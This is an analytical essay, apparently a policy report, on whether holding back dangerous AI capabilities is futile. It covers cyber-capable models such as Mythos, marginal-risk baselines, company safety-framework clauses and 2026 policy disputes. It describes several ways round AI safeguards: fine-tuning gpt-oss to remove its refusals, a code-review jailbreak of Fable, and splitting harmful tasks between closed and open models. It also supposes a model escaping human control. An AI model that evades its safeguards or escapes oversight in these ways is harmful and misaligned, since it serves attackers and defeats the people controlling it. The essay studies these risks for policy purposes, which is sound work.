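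AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. It tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*). A later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also took over a simulated industrial control system (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*). The simulated company network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that the model could compromise a well-protected one.

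Critics soon argued that the restriction was pointless. The security company AISLE gave eight models the code around one of the bugs Anthropic had publicised, and all eight found the flaw, including a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens to run. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the models also suggested plausible ways to exploit it. They did less well on a second bug, which Alibaba's open Qwen3 32B missed. AISLE made the task easier by choosing the code for the models, and its test didn't measure whether they could search whole systems or build working attacks, as Mythos Preview had.

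Three months later, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* described a similar test by Semgrep, another security company. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 39% at finding one common type of vulnerability, against 37% for Anthropic's Claude Code, at about an eighth of the cost of frontier models. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said that Mythos's most important ability was turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that". Kimi K3, released later that month, supports his judgement, since it never reached arbitrary code execution in the AISI and CAISI tests of attacks on Chrome.

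Closed rivals caught up much sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already far above AISI's earlier trend by May, and in July GPT-5.6 did better than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the same set of Chrome attacks. Like the developer that caught up in 2019, OpenAI also held back, limiting access to GPT-5.6's strongest security features through a programme called Daybreak. The US government briefly tried to restrict Anthropic's latest Mythos models with an export control directive, but had withdrawn it by July.

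OpenAI went further in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for cyber capabilities under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities, though OpenAI plans to widen access through Daybreak. By early October 2026 these limits were only about a month old, so it was too early to tell how long such restrictions last.

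Anthropic expects many companies to build models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Open models have recently taken 4 to 7 months to match closed ones on AISI's cyber tests. At that pace, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though Kimi K3's results make the early end of that range unlikely.

### How long the delays lasted

In the AI cases, other developers reached the capability well before the public did. The table separates the two events.

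| What people held back | Time until another group had it | Time until outsiders could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission | None (Paris and Columbia worked on it at once) | About 5 weeks |
| Discovery of plutonium, 1940 | Unclear | About 5 years |
| Full GPT-2 | 6 months at most | 6 to 9 months |
| GPT-3 | 7 months | 23 months, for approved researchers |
| Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks | About 3 months, on one benchmark | No open equal in tests up to Kimi K3 |

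The time in the last column depends on the restraint of everyone who has the capability. Suppose that $n$ groups have it and that each has a chance $p$ of publishing it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that it stays contained for the year is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If each group independently has a 10% chance of releasing a capability, the chance that none does is 53% for six groups and 12% for twenty. This is the best argument that holding back is futile, because when many groups can reproduce a capability, a few groups that won't hold back are enough to end containment.

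However, one group's decision to hold back or publish can make others more likely to do the same. Several GPT-2 replicators adopted OpenAI's approach, and Columbia published once Joliot had refused to wait. Breit's scheme worked partly because the journal editors applied it to everyone, so physicists who held back didn't have to fear that a colleague would publish first. AI developers have no equivalent, since anyone can upload a model without going through an editor.

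The cost of copying also affects $n$. GPT-2 took about $50,000 of computing, which university students could get for free, while GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million. These costs are consistent with the difference in how long the two models stayed contained, but two models aren't enough to show how delay depends on cost.

The earlier capabilities all spread eventually, even though scientists or developers held back. Whether the delay was useful depended on how long people needed it. The secret about carbon had to last only until the end of the war, while Project Glasswing has to last until software companies have repaired the flaws that Mythos finds. Anthropic didn't promise permanent secrecy, and OpenAI didn't attempt it with GPT-2, but people who call restraint futile often have it in mind.

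### Why four cases can't give a rate

These four cases don't show how often restraint fails. One of them, the 2026 case, hasn't ended. Even if all four had ended in diffusion and were a random sample, the true rate of diffusion could be much lower than 100%. If 40% of such efforts ended that way, four out of four would still happen about once in 40 samples ($0.4^4 \approx 0.026$).

These cases aren't a random sample. People remember fission because it led to the bomb, and GPT-2 because OpenAI announced it was holding something back. GPT-2 and GPT-3 also came from the same company and relied on closely related methods, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated cases would. A different choice of cases could make restraint look more or less effective.

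The count also depends on how each case is defined. Fission could be one case that ended in failure in 1939, or two if the successful withholding of 1940 counts separately. GPT-3 stayed contained for 7 months if containment ended when another company had an equal model, and for 23 months if it ended when outsiders could obtain one.

Successful secrets are hard to count, because if a group builds a dangerous model and never tells anyone, historians have nothing to study. OpenAI knew of more than five replications of GPT-2 because it talked to the groups involved, and it noted that it was hard to find out whom to ask about unreleased work. Nobody knows how many other groups replicated the model and kept it secret.

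## How does a rival's release weaken the case for holding back?

In 2019 OpenAI timed the release of each version of GPT-2 partly by how soon someone else might publish an equivalent. Several AI companies have since written similar reasoning into their safety rules. They judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what already exists, including rivals' models. A strong open-weight release therefore makes the next model look less dangerous.

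### Added risk depends on the baseline

For a particular harm, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, the marginal risk of a model is

$$M = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

Here $R_{\text{with}}$ is the risk once the model is available and $R_{\text{baseline}}$ is the risk without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by the difference because most studies of their dangers hadn't clearly subtracted the baseline risk. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information is on the internet.

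Under Kapoor and colleagues' procedure, an assessor names the threat and who would carry it out, then works out how much of the harm already happens and what defences exist. The assessor also looks for evidence that open models add to the harm, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

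When they applied the procedure to two harms, they got opposite answers. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. In judging the software risk, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. Both assumptions were safer in early 2024 than they are now that models such as Claude Mythos Preview can build working attacks.

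Kapoor and colleagues left the choice of baseline open. An assessor can compare an open model with older technology, closed models, or a hypothetical alternative such as selling access to the same model through an API. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two main options. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which baseline to use.

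The pre-AI baseline stays where it is, while the post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. If $R_0$ is the risk before the first model and $R_n$ the risk after the $n$th, a developer using the fixed baseline reports $R_n - R_0$, and a developer using the moving baseline reports $R_n - R_{n-1}$. The two are connected by simple addition:

$$R_n - R_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(R_i - R_{i-1}\right)$$

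Measuring each release against a moving baseline therefore divides the total risk among the releases without reducing it. Limiting the risk each release adds limits the total only if the number of releases is also limited.

### Twenty small increases

Suppose that open developers adopt a rule that a new model may add no more than 5% to the risk from the most dangerous open model already available. Twenty releases follow, and each adds 4%, so every one of them passes. The risk after $n$ releases is

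$$R_n = R_0 \times 1.04^n$$

and after twenty releases it is about 2.2 times what it was at the start.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4% | 4% |
| 2nd | 4% | 8% |
| 5th | 4% | 22% |
| 10th | 4% | 48% |
| 20th | 4% | 119% |

With a fixed baseline, the same 5% limit would have stopped the second release. Chen and Alaga warn more generally that each model can appear safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

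A developer can also get any increase past such a rule by splitting it into smaller steps. A model that added 50% to the risk at once would fail, but nine successive models that each added about 4.6% would all pass and produce the same total increase. This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies already release models in small steps for commercial reasons. Moonshot, for example, released K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

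The number of developers also matters, because the rule applies to each release rather than each year. One company that published two models a year would take ten years to make twenty releases. Five companies that each published four a year would take one year, provided that every new model was more dangerous than the last. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also often too noisy to detect a 4% difference, so a developer who finds no significant increase may have missed a real one.

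The example leaves out anything that lowers the risk between releases. If software companies repaired flaws quickly enough to cancel each 4% increase, the total would stay level and the moving baseline would do no harm. The total could therefore double or stay the same over twenty releases that each pass the test. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what drives the risk, and prepare to bring the total down by the time it becomes unacceptable.

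### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Earlier developers of open models had mostly measured how often the published model refused harmful requests, which is weak evidence of how the model would behave after attackers retrain it.

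The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They began with a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

They then trained it for biology by giving it a web browser, collecting relevant datasets, and having OpenAI's closed o3 model insert errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could practise finding them. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs.

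The table compares the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3 and three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Against o3 (closed) | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
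| Long questions on the stages of a biological attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |

The nonprofit SecureBio ran the four outside tests with OpenAI. Cyber training barely helped. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The researchers attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which more practice on hacking puzzles was unlikely to fix.

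OpenAI used these results to answer two questions in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's rules require extra safeguards. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability even after malicious fine-tuning. The second question, which covered only biology, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any special training.

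DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had therefore helped OpenAI reach its conclusion by publishing their models. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release. They also write that they relied more on the comparison with existing technology than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. But the absolute test alone might have been enough to justify release. Since the results of both tests favoured release, nobody can tell from this case whether OpenAI would have held gpt-oss back if no other strong open model had existed.

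The researchers fine-tuned their own model but not the competitors', so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from DeepSeek or Kimi and overestimated what gpt-oss added. Other choices had the opposite effect. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. An attacker who couldn't fully defeat o3's safeguards would gain more from gpt-oss than the comparison indicates. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might get more out of gpt-oss.

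The test on unpublished protocols fits OpenAI's conclusion least well. PhD biologists wrote it from procedures they had used themselves and nobody could look up, so it is harder to prepare for than most benchmarks. It was also the test on which gpt-oss was clearly ahead of the other open models, even before malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's summary, that other open models came close on most tests, is accurate but gives this result too little weight.

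The baseline of available open models changed during OpenAI's study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the outside tests had only a DeepSeek model for comparison. Now that gpt-oss is also public, anyone who repeated the study on a new open model could count it among the tools attackers already had. On the unpublished protocols, it would set a higher bar than any of the models OpenAI compared it with. If a later risk assessment passed a model because gpt-oss was already available, that would be direct evidence that developers use one open release to justify another.

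Wallace and colleagues advise open developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise bring open models to High or Critical capability even if no single release looked alarming. They also expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace.

### What the companies' rules allow

OpenAI's study compared models to decide on one release, but companies also have standing rules that let them relax their safeguards when a rival is less careful. In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, surveyed these rules in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which commit a company to certain tests and protections as its models become more capable.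 At least six of the thirteen took competitors' models into account in some way.

| Company | What has to be true | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer has passed, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk for the world | Lower the safeguards it requires of itself |
| OpenAI | Another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | Lower the safeguards it requires in that area |
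| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security are about as capable | Adjust how well it protects the model against theft |
| Meta | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Rate the model below its "critical" level |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, offer similar help | Count less added danger |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools offer similar help | Count less added danger |

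In the passages Williams and colleagues collected, only Microsoft of the six companies specifically mentions open-weight models, though an open model could trigger any of the rules. Amazon's only example of an existing tool is internet search, so its baseline may be closer to what was available before AI.

Meta's wording goes furthest, reserving its critical level for a model without which a specified catastrophe "would not occur". If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, neither model meets that definition, because the other would have been enough. Williams and colleagues note that Meta doesn't explain how it applies the rule.

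These provisions became more common between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. OpenAI had no such clause in 2023 and added one in April 2025. Google DeepMind had none in 2024, then announced in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the narrower provision on security. Anthropic made its change before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI made theirs soon after, so the dates don't show whether strong open models were the cause.

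OpenAI attaches the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to rigorously confirm that the rival's model exists and lacks comparable safeguards, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and publicly acknowledge the change. The company must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it. When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and quoted a one-sentence version that omits these conditions, in which OpenAI warned that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

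In its May 2025 wording, Anthropic said that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. It didn't promise to keep its safeguards above the rival's level.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival is weaker than it looks when the rival has published its weights. OpenAI's three main protections against malicious users are training the model to refuse reliably, monitoring for people who get past the refusals, and limiting access to people it trusts. A developer who publishes weights can't monitor users or choose them, and Wallace and colleagues removed gpt-oss's refusals with a short round of training. Almost any closed service with some monitoring would therefore be more protective than a model with published weights. Any real limit on OpenAI would have to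 come mostly from its other conditions, especially its own judgement that the overall risk wouldn't rise.

### Has a company used one of these clauses?

OpenAI has promised to publicly acknowledge any formal use of its clause, so one would be easy to notice. None of the companies appears to have announced one, and Williams and colleagues describe only what the clauses permit. OpenAI has recently tightened its safeguards. On 1 September 2026, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra needed stronger safeguards because the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

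This is only weak evidence that OpenAI wouldn't use the clause, because it has had little occasion to. The best open models were still well behind in building attacks when OpenAI released Astra. If someone publishes a model with similar capabilities and OpenAI still doesn't use the clause, that will be stronger evidence.

Rivals' models may also have had an effect without any announcement, because OpenAI considers them in its ordinary reviews too. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly is in the separate section on marginal risk. A rival's release could therefore influence a decision about Astra's successor without OpenAI formally lowering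 its standard.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is broader than the old exception in one way, because it applies when a rival is close behind, whether or not the rival's safeguards are worse. The change is the clearest case so far of a company making its restraint depend on what others can do, although it concerns pausing development and doesn't mention open weights.

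OpenAI is rewriting its rules too. In May 2026 it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August it announced a rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. The competitor clause was therefore probably still in force then. OpenAI's decision to keep or drop the clause will matter more than its past silence, since it now has a model that calls for its most expensive protections. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts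 the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

Williams and colleagues suspect that these clauses appeal to companies partly because of such costs, although no company's framework mentions the costs. A company that spends a fifth more on computing to monitor its model, while a rival spends nothing on monitoring, has a commercial reason to conclude that its monitoring no longer makes a difference.

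### When a rival's model is a good reason

The moving baseline has a strong defence because it measures what a developer's own decision changes, and that decision is all the developer controls. If a twenty-first model, exactly as dangerous as the twentieth, followed the twenty releases above, it would appear to add 119% to the risk against the fixed baseline, although publishing it might change almost nothing. A rule based only on that number would stop harmless releases and might deprive people of a cheaper or more useful model for no benefit. It would also hold one developer responsible for what twenty others did.

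The argument is strongest for protection against theft. If an equally capable model is free to download, thieves gain little by stealing a company's weights, and the company might as well spend the money it uses to guard them elsewhere. Google DeepMind's clause covers this situation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also seems to permit the comparison with open models for theft protections, though Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits it for protections against misuse.

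Protections against misuse are different because the attacker has to choose a model. A company that relaxes them assumes that everyone the protections stopped could use another model. Suppose a closed model's safeguards stop 100 would-be attackers, 70 of whom know of an equally capable open model and can run it. Removing the safeguards does nothing for those 70 but helps the other 30. The marginal risk is then 30% of what it would be without the rival, which is not negligible.

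Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which the misuse risk would stay the same: attackers know about the rival's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both.

Professional criminals probably know what the best open models can do, since government institutes publish tests of them and the press reports the results. An amateur may use whichever model is best known. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers will know what a model can do, because information about its dangerous capabilities may not be public, and an attacker who doesn't know that a model can help won't look for it.

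Switching to an open model is easy if the model is small or a hosting company rents it out. It is harder for the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which few people have the chips to run themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect the risk from the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they point out that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Smaller copies can spread even more easily. Switching gets easier over time after a release, so a company that assessed it on the first day would have to reassess it later.

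The condition that attackers gain nothing from using both models is the least likely to hold. An attacker can split a harmful task into pieces, give the difficult but innocent-looking ones to a stronger closed model, and give the openly harmful ones to an open model that doesn't refuse. If the closed developer relaxes its safeguards, the attacker can give its model more of the task. This is possible even if the two models have similar overall scores, because their strengths differ. K3, for example, rivals the best closed models at web design but not at cyberattacks. A company that relaxed its cyber safeguards because of K3's general ranking would do so in an area where its own model is much more dangerous than K3.

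It can be hard to tell even whether a rival's model is equally capable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards because it couldn't yet rule out that the model needed them. A company will usually know less about a competitor's model than its own, and it has a financial interest in overestimating that model's abilities and underestimating its safeguards. Open weights make part of this easier, because anyone can download the model, test it and try to remove its refusals, as OpenAI could have done with DeepSeek R1-0528. Open releases are therefore the ones for which a company can most easily gather the confirmation its clause requires.

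For accidents, a rival's model is often no substitute at all. Some chatbots give bad health advice or worsen a user's mental illness, and the number of people harmed grows with the number of people exposed. A second company that drops its safeguards exposes its own users, whatever the first company did. The same applies to a model that escapes human control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

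$$1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$$

which is nearly double. With ten such models it is 9.6%. The marginal risk of the second model is almost as large as that of the first, and a company that assessed it honestly would have no reason to relax. The mistake in these cases is to assume, because a rival is already causing a risk, that one's own contribution to it must be small.

The reasoning also seems wrong for some harms where each company's contribution really is close to zero. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill even without that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for an illness they all helped to cause. An AI company that relaxed a safeguard after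 identifying the danger might be in a worse legal position than the mine owners, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable.

### Open developers compare themselves with the closed frontier

Open developers can treat closed models as part of their baseline, as closed companies do with open ones. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, with Z.ai, which makes the open GLM models. They regard the added risk of an open model as minimal if the model only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They recommend the strictest testing for open models that surpass the most capable closed models, and lighter measures for those well below that level.

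If both sides reason this way, each can use the other's progress to justify its own release. A closed company launches a more capable model, so an open developer's next model falls further below the frontier and qualifies for lighter testing. The open model then raises the baseline for the closed companies. This can happen even if neither side believes the spread of AI is inevitable, because each is only applying its own rule.

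The comparison with a closed model also supports an open release less than it seems to, because the closed developer can still withdraw access. Tse and colleagues allow for this elsewhere, arguing that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and that assessors should judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. They also warn that small increases over successive releases can add up, and want developers to check periodically whether the total has changed what they ought to publish.

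Z.ai has already delayed publishing the full weights of a model, GLM-5.3, citing the danger of misuse. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled conditions, then widened access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

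## Does saying that diffusion is inevitable change what anyone does?

Companies that compare each new model with what already exists can speed up the spread of AI without believing anything about its future. The futility claim is self-fulfilling only if someone believes it, acts on that belief, and would have acted differently without it. This last condition, Biggs's counterfactual, is hard to check for AI developers and governments because they usually have several reasons for acting and choose which ones to give in public.

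A simple model shows when the belief could matter. Suppose a developer compares its gain from publishing a model, $B$, with the harm $H$ that it thinks the model would cause if nobody else offered an equivalent. Let $q$ be the probability, in the developer's opinion, that the same people will get an equivalent anyway. A developer that cares only about the harm it adds will publish if

$$B > (1-q)H$$

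If $H$ is 100 and $B$ is 30, the developer publishes only if it thinks the chance of an equivalent is above 70%, so persuading it that diffusion is inevitable could change its decision. If $B$ is 120, it publishes even if it expects no equivalent. A company in that position can sincerely repeat the futility claim, but the claim doesn't affect its decision.

### Why OpenAI published gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss came out in August 2025, OpenAI had not published a language model's weights since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted at the change six months earlier, within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1, when he said on Reddit that keeping its models closed had put OpenAI on the "wrong side of history". The technology newsletter Interconnected recalled the remark on the day gpt-oss appeared and argued that R1 had paved the way for gpt-oss.

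At a dinner with reporters after the release, Altman gave a reason for it that comes close to the futility claim. If OpenAI hadn't published, he said, "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models". He added that this wasn't the only factor, but it "loomed large" (Fortune, 2025).

Altman's account is the clearest case of a developer citing what rivals would do as a reason to publish, and OpenAI's history supports it. The company kept its language models closed for more than five years and changed course only after Chinese companies published strong reasoning models. Without those releases, it might well have kept its own models closed.

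But Altman was talking about who would supply open models. He didn't claim that publishing was harmless because the capability would spread anyway. In the model above, his expectation raised $B$, because OpenAI would lose influence if developers everywhere built on its rivals' work. Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, likewise saw gpt-oss as a response to a flood of Chinese models. OpenAI's own risk study found that gpt-oss added little to what open models could already do, which suggests that $H$ was small in any case.

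OpenAI also applied the reasoning selectively. Two days after gpt-oss, it launched GPT-5, its new flagship, without releasing the weights. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that even with gpt-oss, the company kept its most valuable intellectual property secret. Whatever Altman believed about Chinese releases, OpenAI still saw a reason to keep its best model closed.

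Altman's prediction could also have helped to defeat itself, like Merton's suicidal prophecies, if gpt-oss had drawn developers away from Chinese models. That doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale. In October 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, but its figures give no sign that OpenAI averted the outcome Altman feared. The gpt-oss release did add two more models that anyone can download.

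### Meta's changes of course

Meta moved from open releases toward closed ones within about a year. It had released its Llama models openly since February 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the best-known defender of open releases among the large American companies. In July 2025 he cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and said that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed.

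On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough to run on a laptop. It also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. In an essay explaining the decision, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world (Nolan 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

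In his essay, Zuckerberg makes the futility claim only about government policy. He wrote that he didn't consider "restricting access to foreign open source models" an effective solution, and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American developers instead. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes another passage, in which he called it important for the United States and its allies to lead in open-source AI. Someone could want their own country's models to spread furthest without believing that diffusion is unstoppable.

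If a belief in inevitable diffusion had guided Meta, the company would have had a similar reason to publish its models throughout. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all released strong open models by the time Zuckerberg urged caution in July 2025. Chinese models improved over the following year, but Meta also had stronger reasons to want attention. Nolan notes that its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that it wanted to reassure investors and win political support. Zuckerberg's two statements are compatible, since neither Muse Glimmer nor Muse Spark 1.2 is a superintelligence. Still, Meta changed its policy twice, so it evidently didn't consider the spread of AI so certain that its policy didn't matter.

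### The June 2026 appeal

In June 2026, security professionals opposed limits on closed models by arguing that they were futile. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, a stronger successor to Mythos Preview, for the members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from both. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, saying it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying. It said the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read a program's code and fix its flaws.

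Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. SC Media, which quotes the letter, counted 126 signatures. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They wrote that people could do the same code review with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models or Moonshot's open Kimi 2.7. They also wrote that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind the best American models" and that the Chinese government probably had better ones it hadn't revealed.

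Stamos drew a distinction that weakens this argument for part of the signatories' request. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said the worrying ability in Fable was writing a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real and can serve as a blueprint for an attack. Only Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could turn a proof of concept into a complete, autonomous attack, yet the signatories wanted the government to lift the order on Mythos 5 as well. Kimi K3, which came out a month later and was stronger than the Kimi model they named, still couldn't build a full attack on Chrome in the government institutes' tests.

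The appeal also claimed both that other models could do everything Fable could and that defenders badly needed Fable. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if other models were equivalent, defenders lost little when Anthropic suspended Fable. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the security company Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other", and pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway, because Anthropic offered it only through Glasswing. The letter's supporters could reply that small differences in quality matter when attackers and defenders are racing to find the same flaws, but those differences would then matter to attackers too.

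Anthropic made the same availability argument, noting that GPT-5.5 offered the capabilities the jailbreak would unlock. Its claim was about a product already on sale, so it is much easier to check than a forecast about unreleased models.

The government had withdrawn its order by July, but the public accounts don't establish that officials acted because the capability was available elsewhere, so this isn't a clear example of the futility claim weakening a restriction. The signatories also argued that the suspension had taken the best tools from defenders, created uncertainty in the market and endangered America's lead. Any of these arguments might have persuaded an official who thought Fable was unique.

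### The July 2026 letter

American officials had been considering limits on Chinese open models for a year before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In summer 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules to restrict the models using its supply-chain security powers. Officials also discussed a security warning about Chinese labs and an executive order requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for failures. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which draws on reporting by Axios, the administration dropped the earlier proposals because some officials thought too much regulation would slow American innovation.

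Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026, after some of the officials who favoured light regulation had left. Senior officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

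Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* that officials would "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He advised against also frightening the large cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". Ball therefore accepted that users would get around a severe restriction, but thought a mild one could still change what banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations used.

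The industry's answer, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the same text and more than 200 signatories, among them OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The signatories mainly argue that open weights let more organisations afford advanced AI, increase competition, which lowers prices and spreads the gains, and let customers keep control of their data without depending on one supplier.

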